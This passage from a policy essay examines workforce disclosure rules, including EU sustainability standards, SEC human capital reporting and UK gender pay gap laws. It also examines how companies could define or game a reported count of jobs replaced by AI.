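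The EU has since cut back both the standard and the number of companies that must follow it. The 2026 Omnibus I directive limits mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in revenue, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026). The garden retailer has almost exactly 1,000 employees, so whether it must report could depend on how it counts seasonal staff. The Commission adopted the revised standards in July 2026, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected by the September deadline (Linklaters, 2026). The standards came into force on November 10 and apply to financial years from January 2027, so the first reports that must use them will appear in 2028. The revision cut the mandatory items across all the standards by more than 60%, according to XBRL International's *Revised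 ESRS become law*.

Despite the cuts, the EU still preferred numbers. According to a memorandum to the Council of the EU, one aim of the revision was to put quantitative items ahead of narrative text where possible. XBRL International, which promotes a format for machine-readable reports, expects that companies will eventually tag each figure electronically so that software can collect the same item from every report.

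BDA (2026), the German employers' federation, argued in June that S1 remained "overly complex and insufficiently simplified". The final text made no major changes to the draft under discussion at the time, according to *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS (3 July 2026) vs EFRAG* (2026), a comparison by IBR-IRE, Belgium's institute of company auditors.

Two features of the revision will make comparison harder. For 2026, companies can use the old standards, the revised ones, or the old ones with some of the new exemptions. They must state which they chose, but investors comparing 2026 reports may be looking at figures prepared under three sets of rules. The second problem will last longer. EFRAG's draft said that companies didn't need to disclose immaterial items, but the Commission barred them from doing so, except as clearly identified additional information. The EU's materiality test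 is wider than the SEC's because it covers effects on workers as well as on profits. Still, a company that judges its turnover rate immaterial must now leave it out, which will create some of the ambiguity about missing information that Commissioner Lee complained about in the United States. Outside reviewers' ability to address this depends on how strictly they check the reports.

### Whether one set of figures misleads

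SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce argued against fixed figures by asking the advisory committee whether uniform requirements could bring out material information from companies of every size, industry and location, and whether they might give investors "false confidence" in the figures' accuracy and comparability. The head of the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes voluntary reporting standards, had made a similar argument in a 2019 letter quoted by Bourveau and colleagues. He predicted that fixed items would "quickly devolve into a 'box-ticking' exercise".

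Normal turnover does differ between industries. A restaurant chain with 80% turnover may be well run, while a chip designer with 20% may be in serious trouble. But this is a reason to compare restaurants with other restaurants. Supermarkets have much thinner profit margins than software companies, and that doesn't justify letting each company calculate profit in its own way. A regulator can also require different figures from different industries. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board recommends that restaurants report how many staff earn the minimum wage, and that chemical companies report injury rates for both employees and contract workers.

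Peirce's worry about false confidence is stronger. It applies most to a rule that sets a figure's name but not its calculation, because readers would assume that two "turnover rates" match. Even a tight definition has this problem when a company uses workers it does not employ. If the garden retailer hires its seasonal staff through an agency next year, its rate for all exits falls from 30% to 18%, although the same people do the same work for the same few months. The advisory committee's count of contingent workers would show the change. The EU standard has a similar count of "non-employees", but only where they are connected to material impacts, risks or opportunities.

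National laws also limit what a multinational company can collect. Bourveau and colleagues note, for example, that French law doesn't let companies gather data on their employees' race. Such limits are a good reason to keep the list of worldwide figures short, but it could still include staff numbers and departures, which every company can count.

The sensible middle course is to require a few figures with fixed definitions, accompanied by text to explain them. The text studies found a lot of praise in what companies wrote freely, but text serves a different purpose when it has to explain a number. The retailer could publish 18% and explain that a third of the exits came from closing two shops. The EU standard takes this approach to the gender pay gap. Every company calculates the raw gap with the same formula and may add an adjusted gap that accounts for factors such as job type.

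FASB's treatment of selling expenses, where each company discloses its own definition, is a weaker version of this. A stated definition warns readers that two figures differ, but doesn't let them convert one into the other. If the retailer publishes 12% and explains that it divides the number who quit by its permanent staff, nobody can work out the 18% without knowing about the 60 dismissals. Publishing the underlying counts (120, 60, 180, 1,000 and 200) would let readers calculate all the rates, but neither the advisory committee nor the EU standard goes this far. The EU's rate combines people who quit with people the company dismissed, and companies don't have to separate them, even though that split matters most to a reader who wants to know whether AI is pushing people out.

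### What AI reports would have to define

Companies counted their employees differently even though "employee" has been defined in tax and labour law for decades. "AI" has no comparable history in workforce reporting, so a rule on AI substitution would need definitions at least as precise as those for "employee". Letting each company supply its own definitions would avoid that work, and the advisory committee's separate 2025 recommendation on AI would have companies state what they mean by the term.

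Suppose an insurer with 5,000 employees makes four changes in a year. It installs software that approves routine claims by fixed rules, and leaves 100 vacancies unfilled as a result. It uses a statistical model trained on past claims for part of its fraud checks, and leaves another 40 vacancies unfilled. It introduces a chatbot built on a large language model, and in customer service it dismisses 60 staff and leaves 90 vacancies unfilled. It closes a team of 50 and sends their work to a contractor that does it with its own chatbot.

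| What the insurer counts as jobs replaced by AI | Jobs | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals due to its own chatbot | 60 | 1.2% |
| The above, plus vacancies left unfilled because of the chatbot | 150 | 3.0% |
| The above, plus the fraud model | 190 | 3.8% |
| The above, plus the fixed-rule software | 290 | 5.8% |
| The above, plus the contractor's chatbot | 340 | 6.8% |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, while the garden retailer's 30% was only two and a half times its 12%. An insurer that reports 60 jobs could have replaced more people than a competitor that reports 200. If both disclose their definitions, a careful reader can see that the figures aren't comparable but can't correct them.

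Companies could also pick the definition that suits them, as they did with workforce figures. Depending on the definition it states, an insurer could accurately report 340 to impress investors or 60 when negotiating with a union.

"Deployed" is just as vague. The insurer might have bought AI licences for 4,000 employees, of whom 1,500 use them every week, and have 200 jobs in which software acts without anyone's approval. It could then report deploying AI across 80%, 30% or 4% of its workforce. The first figure mostly measures purchasing. The last is the most relevant to oversight staffing and deployment risk, because it covers the jobs in which nobody checks a decision before it takes effect.

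Counting jobs "replaced" by AI raises a problem that counting turnover doesn't, because software can take over part of a job. If AI saves 400 claims handlers a quarter of their time, it does the work of 100 full-time employees, but the insurer may not have lost any staff. It could report 100 jobs replaced or none. A rule would have to specify whether firms should count work, people, or both.

The SEC chose not to define human capital because the term's meaning may change. That objection is more serious for AI, because people tend to stop calling software AI once it becomes ordinary. If the insurer decides in its second year that fraud models are just software, its count falls by 40 with no change in who does the work. A definition based on today's language models could be out of date within a few years, and a vague one would allow the variation shown in the table.

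A regulator could reduce the problem by having companies count something more stable than AI. The insurer would report all work that software took over during the year, split by type of software, by whether people were dismissed or vacancies went unfilled, and by whether the software belongs to the company or a contractor. Readers interested only in language models could use those rows, and the total would keep its meaning when the popular term changes. The types of software would still need updating. When they change, companies should publish one year's figures under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can separate a change in the workforce from a change in the rule. The EU's approach for 2026, in which each company picks one version, won't let readers do this.

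## How investors used the disclosures

A workforce figure in a 10-K is useful to investors only if they or their software read it, they can interpret it, and they don't already have it from another source. Interpreting it usually requires last year's figure or a competitor's. The figure must also change what investors do, such as how much they would pay for the shares, how they vote on a director, or what they ask managers.

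Suppose a retailer with 100,000 employees and $400 million in annual profit reports that turnover rose from 18% to 25%. An analyst who thinks it costs $4,000 to replace a shop worker can calculate that the 7,000 extra departures cost about $28 million, or 7% of profit, and lower the forecast of next year's earnings. The analyst couldn't do this if the company had written only that it values its people, or had reported the 25% rate without the earlier one. If the company had published the same figure in another report last autumn, the forecast would already include it.

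### Whether anyone reads them

In a March 2026 survey for the Center for Audit Quality, an organisation for audit firms, 79% of institutional investors said they used annual reports most or all of the time when making investment decisions. Just under half said they relied on earnings releases and analyst calls rather than reading quarterly reports directly, yet only 1% said they didn't use quarterly reports at all. CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, cited the survey in a letter to the SEC and explained this result by saying that many investors get the contents second-hand, through brokers' research or data services such as Bloomberg. A turnover rate is much more likely to reach investors intact this way than a paragraph about culture.

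The survey doesn't show that anyone reads the workforce section in particular. *The Effects of Human Capital Disclosures on Professional Investors' Assessments* provides better evidence. It describes an experiment on whether workforce information affects how professional investors assess a company's risk, and reports "compelling evidence" that they seek such information out. However, people in an experiment have far less competing for their attention than analysts do during annual reporting season.

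Investors in large companies could often find the figures elsewhere. In the September 2022 version of their paper, Bourveau and colleagues also examined companies' voluntary ESG reports. Companies gave about eight workforce figures in these reports, while those that gave any figures in their 10-K averaged 2.5 after the rule. Among companies that issued both documents, 46% gave workforce figures only in the ESG report, 42% gave some in each, and 7% gave them only in the 10-K. More than 80% of S&P 500 companies published an ESG report in 2020, compared with 25% of the others, so a smaller company's 10-K was more likely to contain something new.

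### What share prices show

Bourveau and his co-authors also tested whether share prices moved when companies filed their 10-Ks. They compared each company's return with the market's, from the opening of the day before the filing to the close of the day after. If a company's shares fell by 2.4% while the market rose by 0.1%, the company did 2.5 points worse than the market. The researchers ignored whether a move was up or down, because a workforce figure can be good or bad news and they had no reliable way to judge which. Otherwise, a 2.5-point gain at one company and a 2.5-point loss at another would average to zero, even though both moves suggest that investors learned something from the reports. The researchers then asked whether the moves were larger when a report contained a workforce figure, and whether that difference changed after the 2020 rule.

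Before the rule, the study found no link between workforce figures in reports and larger price moves at the 2,393 companies in its sample. After the rule, reports with workforce figures were associated with larger price moves, but the difference across all companies was small. It was about 1% in industries where the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) recommends workforce figures, and close to zero in other industries. When companies in the first group published one of the recommended figures, the difference was 1.3%, or 1.1% after subtracting the market's return. It was statistically insignificant when companies published figures that weren't on the SASB's list.

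*Regulated Human Capital Disclosures* (Rouen, Bourveau and colleagues, 2022) concludes that investors respond to a workforce figure only if it matters financially to that company and enough of its competitors publish it too. If this is right, most of the disclosures the rule added had little effect on stock prices. By 2022, only 23% of companies published a recommended figure. Among companies that already published figures, all of the later growth came from figures that weren't recommended.

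The weakness of this method is that companies publish the workforce figure on the same day as everything else in the 10-K. Some also announce their earnings within the same three days. Suppose an earnings announcement adds five points to the average price move. If 30% of the companies with workforce figures announce earnings in that window, and only 10% of the others do, the first group's average move will be one point larger, which is nearly the whole effect, even if nobody reads about the workforce.

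The before-and-after comparison removes a difference of this kind if it existed all along, but can't fully remove one that appeared along with the rule. The group of companies publishing figures nearly doubled in size. Companies with weaker profits were also more likely to publish figures, and their shares may move more on any news. The researchers urge caution for the same general reason. The November 2023 version by Bourveau and colleagues leaves the price test out of its abstract and summary of findings, though by then the paper was mostly about why companies stay silent.

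A figure can be useful even if it doesn't move the price within three days. Sycomore noticed the rise in fatal accidents and made enquiries before it sold. An investor might also use a figure to vote against a director months later.

Research on employee turnover also suggests that investors could use better workforce data. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large asset owners, cites a study by Qin Li and colleagues that linked turnover to companies' later share returns. Li and colleagues interpreted the link as a sign that investors hadn't fully accounted for turnover. If so, turnover data would give investors new information, and that information seems to be worth money.

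In *Human Capital Disclosure in Corporate Earnings Call*, Zhou, Shen and Yu (2025) studied 225,719 transcripts of the calls managers hold with analysts after announcing results. Managers were more likely to bring up the workforce after employees rated the company less favourably, or after competitors raised the subject in the previous month. Share prices reacted to both the tone and the length of what managers said about it. The timing problem is at least as bad here, because a call is mainly about earnings, which also move prices. But analysts on a call can ask follow-up questions, unlike readers of a 10-K.

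### What investors ask for

Large investors have asked for similar workforce data for years. According to Quartz, the Human Capital Management Coalition narrowed its 2017 petition to four standard figures: the number of workers by type of contract, labour costs, turnover and diversity. A second group of petitioners, the Working Group on Human Capital Accounting Disclosure, asked the SEC in June 2022 to make companies report what they invest in their workforce. In April 2026 the Council of Institutional Investors asked again for worker types, turnover and the total cost of the workforce. It argued that without this information many investors can't model which labour costs are fixed and which vary with sales.

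The council also quotes Georgiev, who noted that companies published an average of 2.5 workforce figures in the rule's third year and thought it highly implausible that a modern company could be managed on so few. The rule asks for the measures that managers focus on, so his criticism fairly applies to companies' compliance as well as to the rule. A former Johnson & Johnson lawyer told Quartz that the first reports were "lawyer gobbledygook that didn't say much".

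Rouen and colleagues tried to measure demand for workforce disclosure by reading 656 letters that the SEC received about climate disclosure in the year after the workforce rule took effect. About 130 of the letters mentioned human capital, and more than 35% of those came from institutional investors. Almost half asked for more numbers, mostly on diversity, turnover and pay.

Huang's *Human Capital Disclosures Can Impact Share Price*, written for the Center On Executive Compensation, an employers' group, called the inference that large investors need more data "tenuous" because most of the letters didn't mention human capital. Huang also pointed out that Ethan Rouen belongs to the group behind the 2022 petition. Her criticism of the numbers is right, since letters come only from those who care enough to write and don't measure how widely investors hold a view. But it doesn't refute the petitions,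 whose signatories manage trillions of dollars.

Investors' requests only partly match the price evidence. Investors asked for diversity, turnover and pay figures, and companies mostly supplied the first two, but prices reacted only to the figures the SASB recommends. One likely reason is that the investors who write to the SEC are not the ones who set prices in the three days around a filing. A public pension fund may hold shares in nearly every large company for decades, and it wouldn't sell just because turnover rose by two points. It would be more likely to raise the matter with the board or consider it when voting, and neither would show up in a price study. Investors could still be overstating their demand, because asking for information takes almost no effort.

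SEC Chairman Atkins has been describing materiality more narrowly, which matters for investors who use disclosures to decide how to vote. His January 2026 statement covered both investment and voting decisions. In March remarks quoted by the Council of Institutional Investors, he referred only to decisions to buy, sell or hold. In July, he said that information must at least help investors evaluate financial returns to count as material (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*). Under that standard, a pension fund that wanted turnover figures to judge a company's board would have to explain how they affect returns.

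### The overload argument

The January statement opened the SEC's review of Regulation S-K. Atkins's case for cutting requirements is that many of the items companies must report are immaterial and make reports so long that investors struggle to find what matters or stop trying. He adds that reporting takes up a lot of managers' time and leads to large legal bills, and he mentions these burdens alongside a 40% fall in the number of US public companies over the past few decades. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and Business Roundtable (2026), which represents chief executives, support the review.

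*SEC Soliciting Comments On Potential Deregulation Of Public Company Disclosures* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2015 survey in which investors thought the ideal length for a proxy statement, the document companies send shareholders before a vote, was 25 pages. The average for large and mid-sized companies was 80. Exxon told the SEC that it spends 20,000 hours preparing its annual report (10-K) and that the report has nearly doubled in length since 1999.

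CFA Institute checked Exxon's reports and found 62 extra pages, excluding exhibits. Thirty of those pages are financial statements, which follow accounting standards rather than Regulation S-K. It also counted pages in the latest 10-Ks of the seven largest US technology companies. Amazon describes its business in three pages and its risks in 11, while Meta uses six and 37. CFA Institute says it can't find large amounts of immaterial information, and that the real problems are missing information and boilerplate. It says companies often don't meaningfully discuss the human capital measures they use to manage the business. It doesn't accuse them of breaking the rules, which it considers so flexible that they are "virtually impossible to break".

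Atkins and the Council of Institutional Investors both think that 10-Ks contain a lot of useless text, but they disagree about the cause. Atkins blames prescriptive requirements, and partly companies that copy their competitors and won't delete anything, which he calls a "disclosure death spiral". The council asks how Regulation S-K can be to blame when so much of it is already principles-based. On workforce reporting, the council has the stronger argument, because companies wrote the praise in their workforce disclosures under a rule with almost no required items.

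The human capital section also adds little to the length of reports. The seven technology companies' 10-Ks run from 61 to 136 pages before exhibits, so deleting a section of the median length, 430 words, would shorten them by about 1%.

Investors also argue that software has made length matter less. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Bill Foster told Atkins that AI could summarise a thousand pages in minutes and find a crucial footnote that no human reader would reach. Atkins said he had been thinking about this, but asked what investors were getting for the cost of preparing the reports. Foster answered that AI would cut lawyers' costs too, which Atkins called a good point. The AFL-CIO (2026), the largest US federation of unions, noted that the Supreme Court's 1976 warning about burying shareholders in trivial information predated the commercial use of personal computers.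 It suggested that the SEC deal with any overload by making more filings machine-readable.

The investors' reply seems convincing about the burden of reading but less certain about the cost of writing, because a company still has to collect the figures and answer for them, whoever drafts the text. The reply also strengthens the case for fixed figures. Software can find a turnover rate on page 90, but it can't find one that the company left out or reconcile rates that companies calculated differently. As reading takes less effort, missing and inconsistent data account for a larger share of the work of analysing a company.

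### Where the review stands

By July 2026 the SEC had received more than 100 letters. The public file of the letters, *Comments on Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), lists the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS and the asset manager Nuveen alongside corporate law firms and trade groups. In February, Wang, a lawyer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, named the human capital item as one the SEC could consider changing. In November the SEC proposed its changes to executive pay reporting. That proposal would not amend Item 101, so the 2020 human capital rule remains in force as written.

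The idea in the review that matters most for AI reporting may be what Atkins calls a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit anything that Regulation S-K requires if the company judges it immaterial. Several law firms suggested the overlay, and Atkins said in July that it may be helpful. He expects market forces to lead companies to disclose whatever else investors want. This is the unravelling argument again, and companies' record on workforce figures gives little reason to rely on it.

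A materiality overlay would change almost nothing for human capital disclosure, because Item 101(c) already has a materiality test, but it would make a large difference to any fixed figure the SEC required later. If the agency required every company to report how much work AI had taken over, an overlay would let a company omit the number after deciding it was immaterial, and readers would again have to guess why it was missing.

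### Readers who aren't investors

The price evidence is discouraging for AI reports, even those meant only for investors. If investors respond to a workforce figure only when it is financially important and competitors publish it too, they will probably ignore a count of jobs replaced by AI that only a few companies publish. The first companies to report would bear the expense and the bad publicity for little in return.

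Statisticians have a harder problem than investors, because they also need data from the companies that investors don't care about. Suppose 1,000 companies replace jobs with AI. Fifty of them replace 2,000 jobs each and report it as material. The other 950 replace 300 jobs each and report nothing. Annual reports would then show only 100,000 of the 385,000 jobs replaced. A statistician who assumed that all 1,000 companies resembled the fifty would estimate two million, because the materiality test leaves out the companies that replaced fewer jobs.

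Few workers will read a 10-K, and a company-wide total wouldn't tell claims handlers in one office whether their jobs are at risk. Information written for investors can still reach workers indirectly. University of Miami's *Research examines how corporate workforce messaging shapes recruiting* (2026) describes a study by Jung Ho Choi, Dan Li and Daniele Macciocchi of more than 5 million job postings. After the 2020 rule, public companies put more information about diversity in their postings than similar private companies did. But because job postings are advertisements, a company might well mention its diversity programme in one but has no reason to mention how many people on the advertised team it has replaced with software.

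Information has moved more reliably from labour regulators' reporting requirements to investor disclosures than the other way. For example, companies copied figures they already had to report to OSHA and the EEOC into their 10-Ks. AI figures collected first for a labour regulator could reach investors in the same way, and they would include the 950 companies whose numbers no investor would have asked for.

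## What fixed pay figures changed

Every covered British employer must publish the same gender pay gap figures each year, so none can omit them as immaterial or choose the formula that makes the gap look smallest. A 2006 Danish law also made employers report pay by gender, and US public companies must publish the ratio of their chief executive's pay to their median employee's. The British and Danish laws cover only employers above a certain size, so economists can compare covered employers with those just below the threshold. They couldn't make as clean a comparison for the SEC's 2020 rule, which applied to all public companies at once.

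### The British rules

Every employer in Great Britain with at least 250 employees takes a snapshot of its payroll on April 5 each year and has a year to publish the results. It reports the gaps between men's and women's mean and median hourly pay as percentages of men's pay. It also reports the same gaps for bonuses, the proportions of men and women who received one, and the percentage of women in each quarter of its pay range. Companies in the same group report separately. Each employer posts its figures on its own website for at least three years and on a government website that covers every reporting employer.

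About 10,500 firms must report each year, according to *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024). They make up 0.4% of UK firms but 40% of employment. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the rules, can seek court orders and unlimited fines against firms that don't publish, but there is no penalty for having a wide gap.

In a survey before the law, only a third of 855 firms had ever calculated their pay gap, and 3% had made it public. By 2020 the authorities considered every covered firm compliant. Of the firms below the size threshold, fewer than 600 (under 0.1%) publish their figures voluntarily. If voluntary disclosure unravelled as the theory predicts, many more small firms with narrow gaps would have published.

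Fixed formulas didn't prevent every mistake. In the first two years, some firms reported their bonus gap as an amount of money, but readers could see the mistake because they knew the rules required a percentage.

### What the size threshold shows

Blundell and colleagues estimated the law's effect by comparing firms that had up to 50 employees more than the threshold with firms that had up to 50 fewer. A firm with 260 employees has much in common with a firm of 240 and faces the same economy, but only the larger one has to publish. A fall in Britain's pay gap after 2018 wouldn't by itself show that the law caused it, because the gap had already been narrowing for years. Comparing large firms in general with small ones wouldn't show it either, because they differ in many other ways.

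Suppose the gap narrows by four percentage points in firms just above the threshold and by one point in firms just below it. One point is a reasonable estimate of how much the gap would have narrowed without the law, so the law probably caused the other three. This assumes that the gap would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups, as the researchers found it had before 2018.

A firm could also avoid the law by staying at 249 employees, and such firms might have unusual pay. The researchers therefore grouped firms by their size in 2015, before the government began consulting on the rules. About 31% of firms later crossed the threshold, so some in the covered group didn't have to report and some in the other group did. This probably makes the estimated effect too small.

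The data came from an official survey of 1% of UK employees, which employers are legally required to complete. The sample had about 25,000 people between 2013 and 2021. Before the law, women in the covered firms earned about £2.60 an hour less than men, a gap of 16%. The law cut the gap by three percentage points, or 19%, about 50p an hour.

Women's pay didn't measurably change. Slower growth left men's pay 2.9% lower than it otherwise would have been, or about 47p an hour on average pay of £16, which accounts for nearly all of the narrowing of the gender pay gap. Firms gave men smaller increases in bonuses and similar payments rather than cutting their pay, and seem to have promoted fewer of them, although the fall in promotions is statistically clear only in 2019.

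The result is less certain than the headline figure makes it appear. In the year-by-year estimates, the narrowing is significant only in 2019, and only by the loosest usual standard. The pandemic then cut the sample by a quarter. The main estimate also follows the same people in the same firms. When the researchers accounted for people joining and leaving, the narrowing shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

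The figures firms published show even less change. The average firm's median gap was 12% in the first year and stayed between 12% and 13% through 2022/23. These figures are consistent with the study because they also cover much larger firms and depend on which jobs men and women hold, as well as on what the same person earns over time. But a reader who followed only the published figures would have concluded that the law had done very little.

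The Danish law covers much smaller firms, those with more than 35 employees, and requires them to give their employees pay statistics by gender and occupation, but not to publish anything. In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022) used administrative records that link employees to their employers to compare firms on either side of the threshold before and after the law. The gap narrowed by two percentage points, or 13%, again mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. The total wage bill fell, but firms didn't become more profitable. Bennedsen and colleagues think this is because productivity also fell.

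Neither law specified how a firm should narrow its pay gap. A firm can pay women more or pay men less than it otherwise would have, and the second is cheaper.

### Whether the figures have to be public

Austria passed a similar law in 2011. As in Denmark, firms gave the figures only to employees, but a 2023 study by Gulyas and colleagues found no effect on wages or the gender pay gap. The study suggested this was partly because the figures never became public. In Canada, where some provinces published the salaries of university staff, the gap narrowed.

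Blundell and colleagues found two signs that publicity mattered in Britain. In YouGov surveys, firms with wider published pay gaps had worse reputations among women in 2018 and among employees in 2019. Firms that had spent more on advertising before the law, and so presumably cared more about their reputation, also narrowed their gaps the most. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. The pressure was visible in newspapers such as the *Independent*, which named a football club and an airline in a story on the "worst offenders in each sector".

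Men's pay growth slowed in Denmark even though firms' figures weren't public, so publicity isn't essential. A figure that employees can use in a pay negotiation may be enough. But the British figures are the better model for a rule that relies on outsiders, because they are simple enough for a headline and anyone can use them to rank firms. They also reach customers and potential recruits, who would never see a Danish firm's statistics.

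The British government now wants firms to explain their plans as well as report their pay figures. In March 2026 it published guidance on equality action plans to accompany the figures, and it has consulted on mandatory reporting of ethnicity and disability pay gaps, according to Conventus Law's *Is Pay Transparency Coming To The UK?*.

### The chief executive's pay and the median worker's

In the US, the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, made the SEC require public companies to report the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's. The median employee is the one in the middle when a company ranks everyone except the chief executive by pay.

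The CEO pay ratio is as easy to put in a headline as the pay gap, but companies have more say in calculating it. Under the SEC's *Pay Ratio Disclosure* (2015), a company counts its employees on any date it chooses in the last three months of its financial year. A shop chain that hires heavily for Christmas could count its staff in October. Companies can leave out some employees abroad and need to identify the median employee only once every three years. They can also use estimates and their own payroll or tax records. In its *Commission Guidance on Pay Ratio Disclosure* (2017), the SEC said it would not take enforcement action over the use of such records unless a company lacked a reasonable basis for its figure or acted in bad faith.

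The SEC was stricter about part-time staff. Its 2013 proposal barred companies from converting part-time pay into a full-time equivalent because the conversion could make ratios less comparable, according to Covington's *SEC Proposes Pay Ratio Disclosure Rule* (2013). So a company with many part-time employees reports a high ratio even if it pays well by the hour.

Workers seem to have noticed the ratio. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Kemeny, Nathan and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that linked it to more people changing jobs, especially among lower-paid employees. Campaigners value it too. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Nears Proposal to Scale Back Executive Compensation Disclosures* reports that the SEC received 1,031 form letters asking it to keep or strengthen its executive pay rules, and that supporters argued the ratio lets people favour companies that don't enrich executives at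 employees' expense. Neither piece of evidence shows that investors used the ratio to value shares.

### What the SEC proposed in November 2026

On November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed to narrow the group of employees that companies use to calculate the CEO pay ratio. Companies would count only full-time U.S. staff and identify the median employee every five years (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Just Put Executive Pay Disclosure on a Diet*). The ratio would fall at any company whose lower-paid staff mostly work part-time or abroad, even if no one's pay changed.

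Leaving out part-time staff has a reasonable argument behind it. Someone who works ten hours a week earns little in a year even at a high hourly rate, so the current ratio partly measures how many hours people work. But companies could fix this without excluding anyone by reporting hourly pay, as British firms do. Excluding part-time staff would also make new ratios impossible to compare with earlier ones unless companies published both versions for a year.

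The rest of the proposal would move the rules for executive pay towards the approach that already governs human capital disclosure. Companies must now disclose "all plan and non-plan compensation" for the executives the rule covers, but would instead disclose material information relevant to assessing that pay. In *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects disclosure practice to develop over many years and perhaps to differ between industries and companies.

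The proposal would also cut the number of executives covered from five or more to two at most companies, and raise the threshold for reporting perks from $10,000 to $150,000, according to the SEC (2026). Companies would still have to identify their three other highest-paid officers and calculate their pay, because Treasury staff have told the SEC informally that a limit on tax deductions will still apply to those officers' pay. Companies would keep collecting figures they no longer published, as they did with diversity data in 2025.

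These are only proposals, and the current rules still apply. If the SEC adopts the changes in 2027, companies with calendar financial years could use them in 2028 and would have to from 2029, according to Morrison Foerster. The SEC's separate May proposal goes further and would let smaller companies drop the ratio altogether, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* explains. Nearly all S&P 500 companies would still have to report it.

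### Improving the figure without changing anyone's pay

Suppose a hotel group has 1,000 employees, who all work the same hours, and pays its chief executive $5 million. It employs 550 cleaners at $25,000 each (400 women), 250 skilled staff at $50,000 (half women), and 200 managers at $90,000 (75 women). It then outsources 300 of the cleaning jobs, 250 of them held by women, to a company that pays the same wage.

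| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 700 |
| Median pay | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Chief executive's pay ratio | 200 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Women's average pay | $38,300 | $47,900 |
| Men's average pay | $53,100 | $57,100 |
| Gender pay gap (mean) | 28% | 16% |

The hotel group has halved its pay ratio and cut its gender pay gap by more than 40%, although nobody has had a raise and the same people clean the same rooms. The cleaning company has 300 staff, so in Britain it would have to report its gender pay gap too, but if it pays all its cleaners $25,000, the gap among them is zero. Neither company's figures now include the pay difference between the cleaners and the managers.

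The US rule allows this because companies must leave out contractors and leased workers whose pay an unaffiliated company sets, according to Deloitte's *SEC Issues New and Revised Guidance to Clarify Its CEO Pay Ratio Rule*. British firms must count agency workers, but not the staff of an outside cleaning company. Under the SEC's proposal, the hotel group might not need to outsource. If those 300 cleaners worked part-time or abroad, the company would leave them out and report 100 to 1.

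Companies outsource cleaning mainly to save money, and the British and Danish studies don't show that pay reporting made them do more of it. But Blundell and colleagues found that women in covered firms became more likely to leave, though the result failed some of their checks. Kemeny and colleagues studied firms near the same threshold with different data and put the increase at 1.4 percentage points relative to men, or about a tenth of the previous rate, in a draft paper whose results may change. A firm's pay gap narrows when low-paid women leave, whether they quit in anger at the published figure or the firm pushed them out.

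### What firms would do to an AI figure

Suppose a government required every large employer to publish, on a public website and under its own name, the share of its jobs that AI replaced each year. The British experience suggests that nearly all of them would publish, including those that had never counted these jobs. Newspapers would rank them within days. Some employers would then replace fewer people, or replace them more slowly, just as British firms slowed the growth of men's pay.

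Others would change how they replaced people. The insurer described earlier used its chatbot to replace 150 customer service jobs, dismissing 60 people and leaving 90 vacancies unfilled. If the figure counted only dismissals, the insurer could wait for those 60 to quit, cut the same 150 jobs and report zero. If the figure included vacancies, the insurer could close the department and hire a contractor that used its own chatbot. The contractor never employed anyone for that work, so it would report zero too, like the cleaning company with no pay gap. An employer could also call the cuts a reorganisation, which would be hard to disprove because companies reorganise when they install software.

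Almost everyone agrees that a smaller pay gap is better, but people would disagree about whether this figure should be high or low. Investors may reward an insurer for replacing 150 jobs while its customers and staff object, so companies would have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate the figure. A public ranking would add to both pressures and make the published total less reliable for statisticians, who don't need employers' names.

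The hotel example suggests that counting contractors would be a partial remedy. If the group had to include the people who clean its rooms under contract, its ratio would stay at 200 to 1 and its gap at 28%. An AI figure that covered contractors' software would work the same way, but the insurer would have to ask its contractors how much of its former work their software now does, and it would need contracts that require them to answer.

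## Reporting jobs replaced by AI

No company record shows how many jobs AI replaced. To calculate that number, a company would have to compare its current staff with the staff it would have had without AI, and nobody can observe the second number. A pay gap is easier to report because a British employer can calculate it from its payroll, and anyone else with the same payroll should get the same answer.

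### What "caused by AI" could mean

A hypothetical support centre has 200 staff. During the year, calls fall by 20% because the company is selling fewer products, and a new chatbot answers a quarter of the remaining calls. The centre then needs 120 people (200 × 0.8 × 0.75), so it cuts 80 jobs. Without the chatbot it would have needed 160, so the chatbot accounts for 40 of the losses. But if sales had not fallen, the chatbot would have removed 50 jobs. The two figures differ because ten of the jobs would have gone with either change alone.

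The legal wording can make the possible answers differ much more. If a rule covers jobs lost "in full or in part" because of AI, the company could report all 80, since it made one decision to shrink the centre and the chatbot was part of the reason. If a rule covers only jobs lost wholly because of AI, the company could report none, since falling sales also contributed. It could defend reporting 0, 40, 50 or 80 jobs, even though it knows exactly how many calls it lost and why.

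A real company would have to guess at much of this. Calls might have fallen because customers hated the chatbot, or because a competitor used AI to undercut the company's prices. In the second case, the centre lost those jobs because of the competitor's AI, not its own software.

With this much discretion, a company can give whichever answer suits its audience. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) describes a letter to shareholders in which Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, attributed to AI a cut from about 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000. In June 2026 the software company Oracle reported in its 10-K that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. It wrote separately that its use of AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", which does not show how many jobs AI replaced.

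### New York's checkbox

New York was the first state to ask employers that report layoffs whether technology contributed to them. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's Department of Labor to collect more information from companies that file WARN notices. In March, the department added a checkbox to the form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

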